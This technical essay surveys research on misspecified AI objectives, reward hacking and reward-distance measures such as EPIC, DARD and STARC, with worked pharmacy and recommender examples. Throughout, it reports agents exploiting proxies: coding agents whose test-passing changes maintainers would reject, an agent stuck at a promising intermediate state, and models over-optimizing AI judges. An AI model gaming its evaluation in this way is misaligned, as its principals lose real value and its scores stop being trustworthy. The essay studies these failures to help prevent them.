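The theorems describe the result of complete optimization. They don't predict how fast an agent will reach it, or whether it will. The actual pharmacy AI is bad at saving money, so it stops well short of ordering nothing. Marklund and colleagues cite several proposals to reduce the risk from flawed objectives by limiting optimization power. Later theorems examine how large the loss from such objectives can be.

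AI coding agents provide an example of partial neglect. They often have to change a program so that it passes automated tests, which can't check everything its maintainers care about. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback. The tests clearly left out something important, but the agents hadn't reduced it to the lowest possible level, since maintainers would have accepted the rest of the changes.

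Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a model that fits this pattern better. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns, and acts as if quality i had the weight

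$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the principal's weight, $r_i$ is the weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's aims, drives the agent.

Suppose the pharmacy AI has 100 hours of computing time to divide between finding low prices and checking for dangerous drug combinations. The hospital values both tasks equally but scores only the prices. All the weights are 1, and the benefit of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split is 50 hours each, for a total benefit of 14.1. If λ is 0.5, the AI spends 80 hours on prices and 20 on safety, for a total of 13.4. The time spent on safety approaches zero only as λ approaches 1, and the total then approaches 10.

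Wang and Huang prove that an agent never spends more than the ideal effort on the unevaluated qualities, and that the principal always loses something. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker when evaluated and unevaluated qualities improve together. The pharmacy example contradicts their claim that an agent will neglect an evaluated quality if the evaluation gives it less weight than the principal does. If the evaluation gives prices a weight of 0.9, the AI spends 78 hours on them instead of 50, because the evaluation gives safety even less weight.

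Their model also predicts that evaluations will cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. However, the share covered doesn't determine the principal's loss, because most of those pairs may hardly matter, while a single omission, such as the check for drug combinations, may matter a great deal.

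### How low are the floors?

The guarantee in Theorem 2 applies only if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, and Neth objects that it might not be. If the hospital starts with half a unit each of savings and medicine, its utility is −1.21. If the floor for medicine is 0, the AI drives medicine down to 0, but the hospital's utility still rises slightly, to −1.14.

Neth also argues that the compactness condition excludes reasonable utility functions. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, then every possible state has utility above u when u is low enough. The set of acceptable states then includes every state the constraint allows, and this set is not compact. Yet incomplete proxies can do harm even if the harm has a limit.

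Neth therefore replaces compactness with two simpler conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is best for the principal, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's.

Combined with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the agent's final state has positive regret. Actual Balance implies the stronger conclusion that the final state is worse than the starting one. If the hospital starts with 1 unit of each attribute, both conditions hold. If it starts with half a unit of each, only Minimal Balance holds, so the AI can improve on the starting state but still miss the best possible one.

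Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, because it includes the claim that the floor is worse than the present. But the hospital can check it by asking whether any amount of savings would make up for having no medicine. That is easier to answer than whether a set of states is compact, and it only requires the hospital to rank states, whereas compactness can depend on the numbers the hospital assigns to them.

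### Keeping the unmentioned attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the agent to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy also scores the remaining attributes exactly as the principal would, given the current levels of the omitted ones, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the pharmacy, an AI that starts with half a unit of each attribute and cannot change medicine can raise savings to 1.5. This raises the hospital's utility from −1.21 to −0.83, close to the best possible value of −0.74.

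The rule can also block useful changes. The recommender starts with 7 each of diversity and well-being, which use 98 of the 100 units of resources. If both have to stay at 7, the agent can't improve revenue and engagement, and utility remains at 16 instead of rising to 20.

To enforce the rule, the principal would have to protect attributes that they were unable to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult, and a reviewer of their paper pointed out that the rule can be undesirable in a changing world. If the objective doesn't mention the height of a growing tree, the agent has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The same fault led an agent to take the sushi off the conveyor belt when its designers used the starting state as the baseline.

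### Changing the proxy over time

The other remedy is to let the principal inspect the state at regular intervals and then give the agent a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because between inspections the agent could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest choice is therefore to switch the agent off immediately.

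Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning it reduces unmentioned attributes only as much as it needs to in order to increase the proxy. They prove that if the proxy mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. The principal has to update the proxy before the agent changes the world too much, so the agent must act slowly relative to how often the principal checks.

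In the recommender, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy should include revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the agent. But the method can also get stuck. If three attributes are at 3 and the fourth is at about 8.5, the three lower attributes are the most sensitive, and a proxy limited to two attributes can't include them all. The guarantee then no longer applies, and utility is only 17.5.

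Combining the remedies solves this problem. The proxy includes the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps all the others fixed while it trades the abundant attribute for a scarce one. The principal then picks new attributes for the next round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state if the compactness condition holds, returns never increase (U is concave) and the constraint C is convex.

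To calculate the sensitivities, the principal must know the slopes of both the utility function and the constraint for every attribute, including those that nobody can measure. The same reviewer noted that a principal who knew the true utility function could just give it to the agent instead, and Neth makes a similar objection. This objection is a little too strong, because the principal needs only the slopes at the present state. A hospital manager may know that antibiotics matter more than savings this week without knowing how the two compare in every possible situation. But the manager still can't rank an attribute that no one has thought of.

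Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which the principal watches only whether things are getting better or worse overall and stops the agent when they start to get worse. On the recommender's route, this would mean stopping at 20. The method isn't guaranteed to reach the best state, and it can be hard to tell even whether things are improving. If the pharmacy AI cancels an order for a rare drug, the shortage may not show up for months, and by then a flu epidemic may be making things worse anyway. The principal must also be able to stop the agent, so the agent must not resist being switched off.

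Developers of language models already update their proxies. They train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, train the language model to score well on it, then collect new human feedback and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this procedure on a controlled benchmark and found that models tended to exploit flaws in the reward model less with each round, as the reward model came closer to the true preferences. However, some choices of starting point for each round often failed to undo the damage from early rounds. New feedback can also correct only what raters can notice. Someone who compares two recommended videos can judge whether they are interesting, but not what a year of such recommendations would do to a community.

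## How large a loss a nearly correct objective can cause

An objective may cover everything the principal values and still get some of the numbers slightly wrong. In some environments, even this slight error makes the available policy that is worst for the principal score highest on the agent's objective.

### Rewarding a step toward the goal

Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that learns from the choice can mistake the means for the end and serve more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to study how much harm this mistake can do.

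The agent starts in a *common* state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of entering the *instrumental* state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal* state, which is the principal's real goal and has a large reward M. After one step there, it returns to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step in the long run, without discounting. The best policy always moves. A round trip takes 1/ε steps in the common state on average and one step in each of the others, and it earns M − 1, so the average reward is

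$$r^*=\frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon+2}=\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 999/102, or about 9.79. The worst policy enters the instrumental state and stays there, which gives an average of −1.

The *value* of a state, V\*(s), is the total amount by which future rewards under the best policy, starting from that state, exceed the long-run average. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. A proxy $\hat R$ *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, for some positive c and some constant k,

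$$c\hat R(s)+k=(1-\beta)R_P(s)+\beta V^*(s),\qquad 0<\beta\le 1$$

Here is the proxy for β = 0.02, with c = 1 and values measured from the common state:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Terminal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

This proxy's largest error is about 20 on a scale of 1,000, and it rewards the goal more than fifty times as much as the step before it. But an agent that stays in the instrumental state collects a proxy reward of 18.6 at every step, while one that keeps returning to the goal averages 10.0. The agent therefore stays in the instrumental state forever. The principal's regret is 9.79 − (−1) = 10.79 per step, the largest possible in this environment, so the normalized regret is 1.

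In general, the agent stays if the proxy reward of the instrumental state is higher than that of the common state and also satisfies

$$\hat R(\text{instrumental})>\frac{\hat R(\text{common})+\varepsilon\,\hat R(\text{terminal})}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The right-hand side is 9.9 here. When ε is small and M is large, the condition holds once β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M, which equals 0.011 in this example. At β = 0.010 the agent follows the best policy and has no regret, but at β = 0.012 it follows the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed, nonzero degree of conflation leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

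A common way of learning rewards can produce this error. People compare two short clips of behavior, and the algorithm assumes they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. If they do, and each clip is a single step from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value function plus a constant. That is conflation of degree 1, and with ε = 0.01 the agent gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. In a 2018 experiment that the paper cites, an agent with a learned reward function played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key it needed and stayed at the top.

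The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in a promising one. For example, a cured patient leaves therapy, so an AI therapist might keep a patient with obsessive handwashing practicing one-minute delays before washing and never progress to a cure.

Designers who know they are rewarding progress can avoid the problem with a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state, loses the same amount when it moves back, and earns nothing extra by standing still. But when the reward function is learned, designers may not know how much of the reward is for progress.

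### Comparing with ignorance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, argues that a sufficiently capable agent normally causes very large losses when it maximizes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. The paper defines a very large loss by comparison with two kinds of ignorance.

The *contemporary value* is the expected true reward of the best policy someone could choose while knowing nothing specific about the environment or what the principal wants. The *primordial value* is the highest expected true reward they could get by instead choosing an objective, with the same lack of knowledge, and giving it to an agent that knows the environment perfectly. The primordial value can be far below the contemporary value. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent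 robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the images that score highest.

Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a *catastrophe threshold*. They allow the threshold to be anywhere from the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it to the contemporary value. At the upper end, an agent's performance counts as catastrophic even if it leaves the principal only slightly worse off than before.

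They think of the contemporary value as the principal's position before deploying any AI. That is reasonable for a coding agent whose random changes nobody would accept, but not for an AI that is already driving a car.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a proxy must carry if the agent is to reach the threshold. Let v be the threshold and q the primordial value plus half the standard deviation. For each outcome, take the best chance that a fully informed agent would have of bringing it about, averaged over possible environments, and let a be the highest such chance for any outcome. Then

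$$I(R_P;\hat R)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy. A principal who describes their wishes in a k-bit message can convey at most k bits of it. The bracket is a *KL divergence*, the log-ratio of two probability distributions averaged under the first. Here, the two distributions are for coin flips that land heads with probability v and q.

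If v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.33 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a safe objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, but the principal has to write the objective before anyone knows which one. An outcome chosen from a group without any information has a 1% chance of being worth 1. Raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the group, and the principal has to provide this for all million groups.

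A principal who communicated only by comparing pairs of outcomes would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each answer conveys at most one bit. However, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and much of it is about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, meaning a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a plan for all contingencies might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket grows very slowly as q shrinks, and is only about 500 bits even when q is 10⁻³⁰¹. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, q would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. It could conceivably be that small if nearly every possible record is gibberish, but then the conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the principal can't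 describe good records with a general rule.

### Are the premises realistic?

The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, if the hospital says it likes a year in which every patient gets antibiotics on time, the agent learns nothing about a year that differs by one delivery. Real preferences are correlated across similar outcomes, so a learned objective that scores such outcomes similarly would usually be right.

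Marklund and colleagues offer a partial reply by dividing outcomes into cells. The true reward is the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The same bound then holds, except that a is now the best chance of reaching some outcome in a cell. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If an agent in a deterministic environment can reach either all of a cell or none of it, a stays the same.

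The reply depends on that all-or-nothing assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, so the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. The truth is presumably in between. But if an outcome is a complete record of prompts and logs, two records can be equally good for the hospital and differ only in when a nurse sent a message. The agent can't choose that time, so at most one of the two records may be attainable.

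In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give some direct experimental evidence of generalization. They used a large AI model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of these comparisons to predict its preferences. Then they took 128 new prompts, sampled 8,192 answers to each, and used the small models to pick the best. The gold scores of the chosen answers rose steadily with the amount of training data. If rewards were independent across answers, comparisons of old answers would not have helped the small models choose among new ones.

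The gold score improved slowly with more comparisons. The gain was nearly linear in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. The experiment also tested only answers that an ordinary language model would produce anyway. An agent that searches much harder may find outcomes unlike any that people have compared, and the worry about catastrophe is mostly about those outcomes.

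The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the principal writes the objective without knowing the environment. A hospital manager knows much about which suppliers exist and what they can deliver, and so can skip most of the contingency plan. But dropping the independence assumption could also make things worse. If it is easier to wreck a supply chain than to improve one, bad outcomes will be overrepresented among the attainable ones.

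Finally, the objective stays fixed while the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that updating it would reduce the burden on the principal, who could then judge the outcomes within reach instead of preparing for every possibility. As with objectives that leave things out, the updates have to keep pace with the agent. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a proxy to match an expert model's numerical scores. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but the language model was over-optimizing it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust.

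### Why a little optimization can help

A poor objective can still be useful to an agent that optimizes it weakly. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from P₀, an equal mixture of the best policies that someone could choose in ignorance, and shift probability toward policies that score well on the proxy:

$$P_\lambda(\pi)\ \propto\ P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda\hat V(\pi)}$$

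Here $\hat V(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the *optimization pressure*. At λ = 0 the agent achieves the contemporary value. The theorem is that, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy carrying at most that many bits and a λ > 0 for which the agent achieves more than the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value.

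The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. The noise cancels on average, so a small increase in the pressure λ from zero always raises expected true value, at a rate proportional to the variance of true value among the policies in the mixture.

Suppose two suppliers look equally good to the hospital, but one is worth 70 and the other 50. Choosing at random is worth 60 on average. A proxy that picks the better supplier 51% of the time carries only about 0.0003 bits about which one is better, but following it is worth 60.2 on average. The example suggests that the gain the theorem guarantees may be tiny. The theorem also doesn't specify which value of λ the principal should use.

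More optimization pressure eventually becomes harmful if the proxy has serious errors. According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under fairly general conditions the true reward either moves in one direction as pressure increases or has exactly one turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates such a curve for a model with five possible outputs, where the proxy overrates two that are rare and bad. True reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20, losing most of the gain but staying above its starting value.

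### Measured curves of true and proxy reward

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first measured this pattern systematically for learned reward models in 2022. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of the results, the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, then declined.

Recent experiments have found the same pattern with newer training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and this score was the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model on separate benchmarks.

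| Subject and model size (parameters) | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 97.2 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 96.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 92.7 |

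In the first of these runs, the gold score peaked around step 240. The cheap judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge could not cause this, because it would shift one curve without changing its shape. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step reduced the gold score's decline in most runs but did not eliminate it.

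To compare these losses with the catastrophe threshold, we need to know whether the model ended up worse than it began. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with a weak judge. Its score on the HealthBench benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but remained higher than at the start. With a strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

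But when Mahmoud and colleagues asked other AI judges to compare whole answers without a list of criteria, the judges preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the judges ranked it lower largely because of qualities that the criteria omitted.

A more accurate proxy does not always produce a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to match a gold judge's preferences between short stories, then used them to train story-writing models. A version of one judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time produced a better writer than a version saved later in its training that agreed 82.3% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that a proxy's errors about the best answers affect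 performance far more than its errors about the rest, which may explain this result. As a model improves, more of its answers score highly, so a judge that is accurate on average can still fail on the high-scoring answers that matter most.

Letting the writing model move further from the original model didn't always lower its gold rating. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty for doing so, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on a chess-style rating scale. But a high gold rating doesn't guarantee good stories, because the gold judge is a model trained on Reddit votes. One writing model began 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating was highest.

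## Distances between objectives as bounds on regret

In the three-state example, a proxy whose largest error was about 2% of its scale led an agent to the worst available policy. The size of a proxy's errors is therefore a poor guide to regret. Several researchers have looked for a better measure of the distance between two reward functions, so that a small distance would guarantee, before anyone trains or runs an agent, that regret will be small.

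The usual way to judge a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and score the agent's behavior by the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It takes a lot of computation and covers only the test environment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

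### Why plain distance fails

Suppose the hospital buys from one of three suppliers each day, and the true rewards for buying from North, Central and South are 10, 8 and 0. We can treat this reward function as the point (10, 8, 0) and measure its straight-line distance from other reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives (1,000, 800, 0), which is 1,268 away, yet the two functions rank all policies identically.

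Skalse and colleagues point out that two functions can also be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, the functions at (0.1, 0.08, 0) and (−0.1, −0.08, 0) are only 0.26 apart, but any policy that beats another under the first function loses to it under the second.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

A better distance has to ignore every change to a reward function that doesn't affect how it ranks policies. One such change is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The other two involve rewards that depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and action.

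*Potential shaping* is Ng and colleagues' method for safely rewarding progress. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁). Over an endless run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent's policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

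*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

If a supplier delivers on time nine times in ten, the hospital's expected reward for placing the order is 9 whether it assigns 10 to a timely delivery and 0 to a late one, or 9 to both.

Skalse and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. A distance between reward functions therefore needs to ignore only these changes.

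### Standardize, then measure

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues build in three steps:

1. Remove shaping and redistribution from both reward functions.
2. Divide each result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the first step, one can pick any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Let V(s) be the value of following it from state s, according to the reward function R. Then replace R with

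$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]-V(s)$$

This is how much better it is to take action a once and then act randomly than to act randomly from the start. Averaging over s′ removes any redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel too.

The three-supplier example has only one state, so the first step subtracts the average reward of 6, turning (10, 8, 0) into (4, 2, −6). This vector has length √56, or about 7.48, and dividing by that length gives (0.53, 0.27, −0.80). The version multiplied by 100 gives the same result. If the last step uses straight-line distance, the distance is 0 for reward functions that rank policies identically, 2 for exact opposites, and √2, or about 1.41, for two that are uncorrelated after standardizing.

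### Soundness and completeness

A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for every true reward and every proxy, whenever the proxy values policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$V_P(\pi_1)-V_P(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi V_P(\pi)-\min_\pi V_P(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_P,\hat R)$$

The left-hand side is what the principal loses if an agent moves from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket is the range used to normalize regret. A small distance therefore limits the principal's loss from any policy change that doesn't lower the value under the proxy, whether or not the agent reaches the proxy's optimum.

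A distance is *complete* if it also gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some move makes the principal lose at least L times the range times the distance without lowering the proxy. A large distance then always means that a harmful move exists. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

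The table shows both properties at work for the three suppliers. Losses are fractions of the range between the best and worst policies.

| Proxy rewards (North, Central, South) | STARC distance from (10, 8, 0) | Loss if the agent maximizes the proxy | Largest loss from a move that doesn't lower the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 800, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 10, 0 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 9, 0, 6 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.93 |
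| −10, −8, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, an agent that maximizes the proxy buys from Central and loses 2 of the 10 points of true value. An agent could also switch from always buying from North to buying from Central 80% of the time and from South 20%. Both policies are worth 8 under the proxy, but the true value falls from 10 to 6.4.

The proof of soundness works because if two standardized reward functions are close, every policy has nearly the same value under both. If the two values differ by at most δ for every policy, then switching to a policy with an equal or higher proxy value can reduce the standardized true value by at most 2δ.

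Skalse and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy leads to each transition, with later transitions discounted. A policy's value is the sum, over all transitions, of this discounted frequency times the reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which value rises fastest. If the true reward and the proxy define different directions, the policy can change in ways that lower its true value while its proxy value stays constant. True value can fall faster as the angle between the directions grows, up to a right angle.

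Together the theorems make the measure essentially unique. For any sound and complete distance, the largest normalized loss lies between L times the distance and U times the distance. If d₁ and d₂ both have this property, then

$$d_1\le\frac{U_2}{L_1}\,d_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_2\le\frac{U_1}{L_2}\,d_1$$

so neither can be small while the other is large. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how one should measure the distance between reward functions.

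That seems too strong, because the theorems don't limit the size of the constants. Normalized loss can't exceed 1, so the upper bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/U. A developer who doesn't know U can't tell whether a distance of 0.1 is reassuring. Two STARC distances can also rank the same pair of proxies differently.

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues had proposed the first distance of this kind, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes shaping with a formula that doesn't refer to how the environment behaves:

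$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently of one another. The EPIC distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions. It runs from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for the proxy loses at most

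$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_P\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_P,\hat R)$$

compared with the best policy for the principal. $\lVert R_P\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward function, and K is larger when the sample poorly covers the transitions that these two policies produce. Because the formula for C ignores the environment's behavior, the bound can also apply to environments that nobody has tested.

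The researchers tested this in a simulated maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned reward functions at EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced agents that scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced agents that scored −27 and −31. The low-distance reward functions also led to far better scores than the other two when the researchers moved the wall.

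They also designed a reward function that the measure would wrongly rate as close to the true reward. It matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when measured on transitions from an expert who never went near that spot, but an agent trained on the designed reward scored −30. Adding random wandering to the expert's transitions raised the distance to 0.4.

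A more basic problem is that EPIC doesn't remove redistribution over next states. Suppose a truck is equally likely to reach the hospital in the morning or the afternoon, whatever the pharmacy AI orders. Two reward functions each add 100 for a morning arrival and subtract 100 for an afternoon one. The first also gives 1 for ordering the right drug and −1 for the wrong one, and the second does the reverse. Because the AI can't influence the truck, the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders. But the arrival times dominate the correlation, which is 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is 0.01, while the STARC distance is 2.

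Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment, with an EPIC distance as close to zero as one likes and the largest possible normalized regret. This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' bound, because that bound grows with the size of the reward function. In the truck example, the bound on the loss is at least 16/(1 − γ), while the gap between the best and worst policies is only 2/(1 − γ).

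EPIC's result would make more sense if the hospital might later be able to choose when the truck comes. The two functions would then agree on what matters most. A distance meant for every environment has to count differences that are harmless in the current one. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can put a lower limit on regret in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions have no effect.

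Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Learned reward functions aren't trained on such transitions, so the rewards they assign to them may be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), averages over next states that a model of the environment predicts. In simulations of navigation and of a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

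DARD has no proven bound on regret, and one of its terms can still include impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does. In that environment, two reward functions that are both zero on every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance.

Both measures also need a large sample of transitions. In a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add averaging terms to EPIC's formula to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. They leave out STARC because computing V can take about as much computation as training an agent, and direct comparison was supposed to avoid that. Skalse and colleagues' method needs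 V for only one fixed policy, which is easier than searching for the best policy but still takes work in a large environment.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures in small, randomly generated decision problems with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They computed the best policy for each of two reward functions, found its normalized regret under the other, and averaged the two regrets. Randomly generated reward functions are nearly always unrelated, so the researchers moved from one to the other in 16 small steps to include some close pairs. This gave 49,152 pairs. They also varied how each measure computes sizes and distances, for instance by adding absolute values instead of squares.

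| How the measure adjusts rewards before rescaling | Correlation with regret, standard version | Correlation with regret, best version tested |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The first column of results is the fairest comparison because it uses squares for all four measures. STARC's lead over DARD nearly disappears when comparing the best version of each. The choice of version also matters within the STARC family, whose members had correlations between 0.71 and 0.87 even though they are equivalent up to constants under the theorems.

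The 49,152 pairs come from only 192 environments, and neighboring steps produce very similar pairs, so there are far fewer independent tests than pairs. The problems also had none of the structure of a real pharmacy, where some states are dead ends and a few decisions matter much more than the rest.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must move its fingertip to a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling.

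| Reward function compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Distance expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

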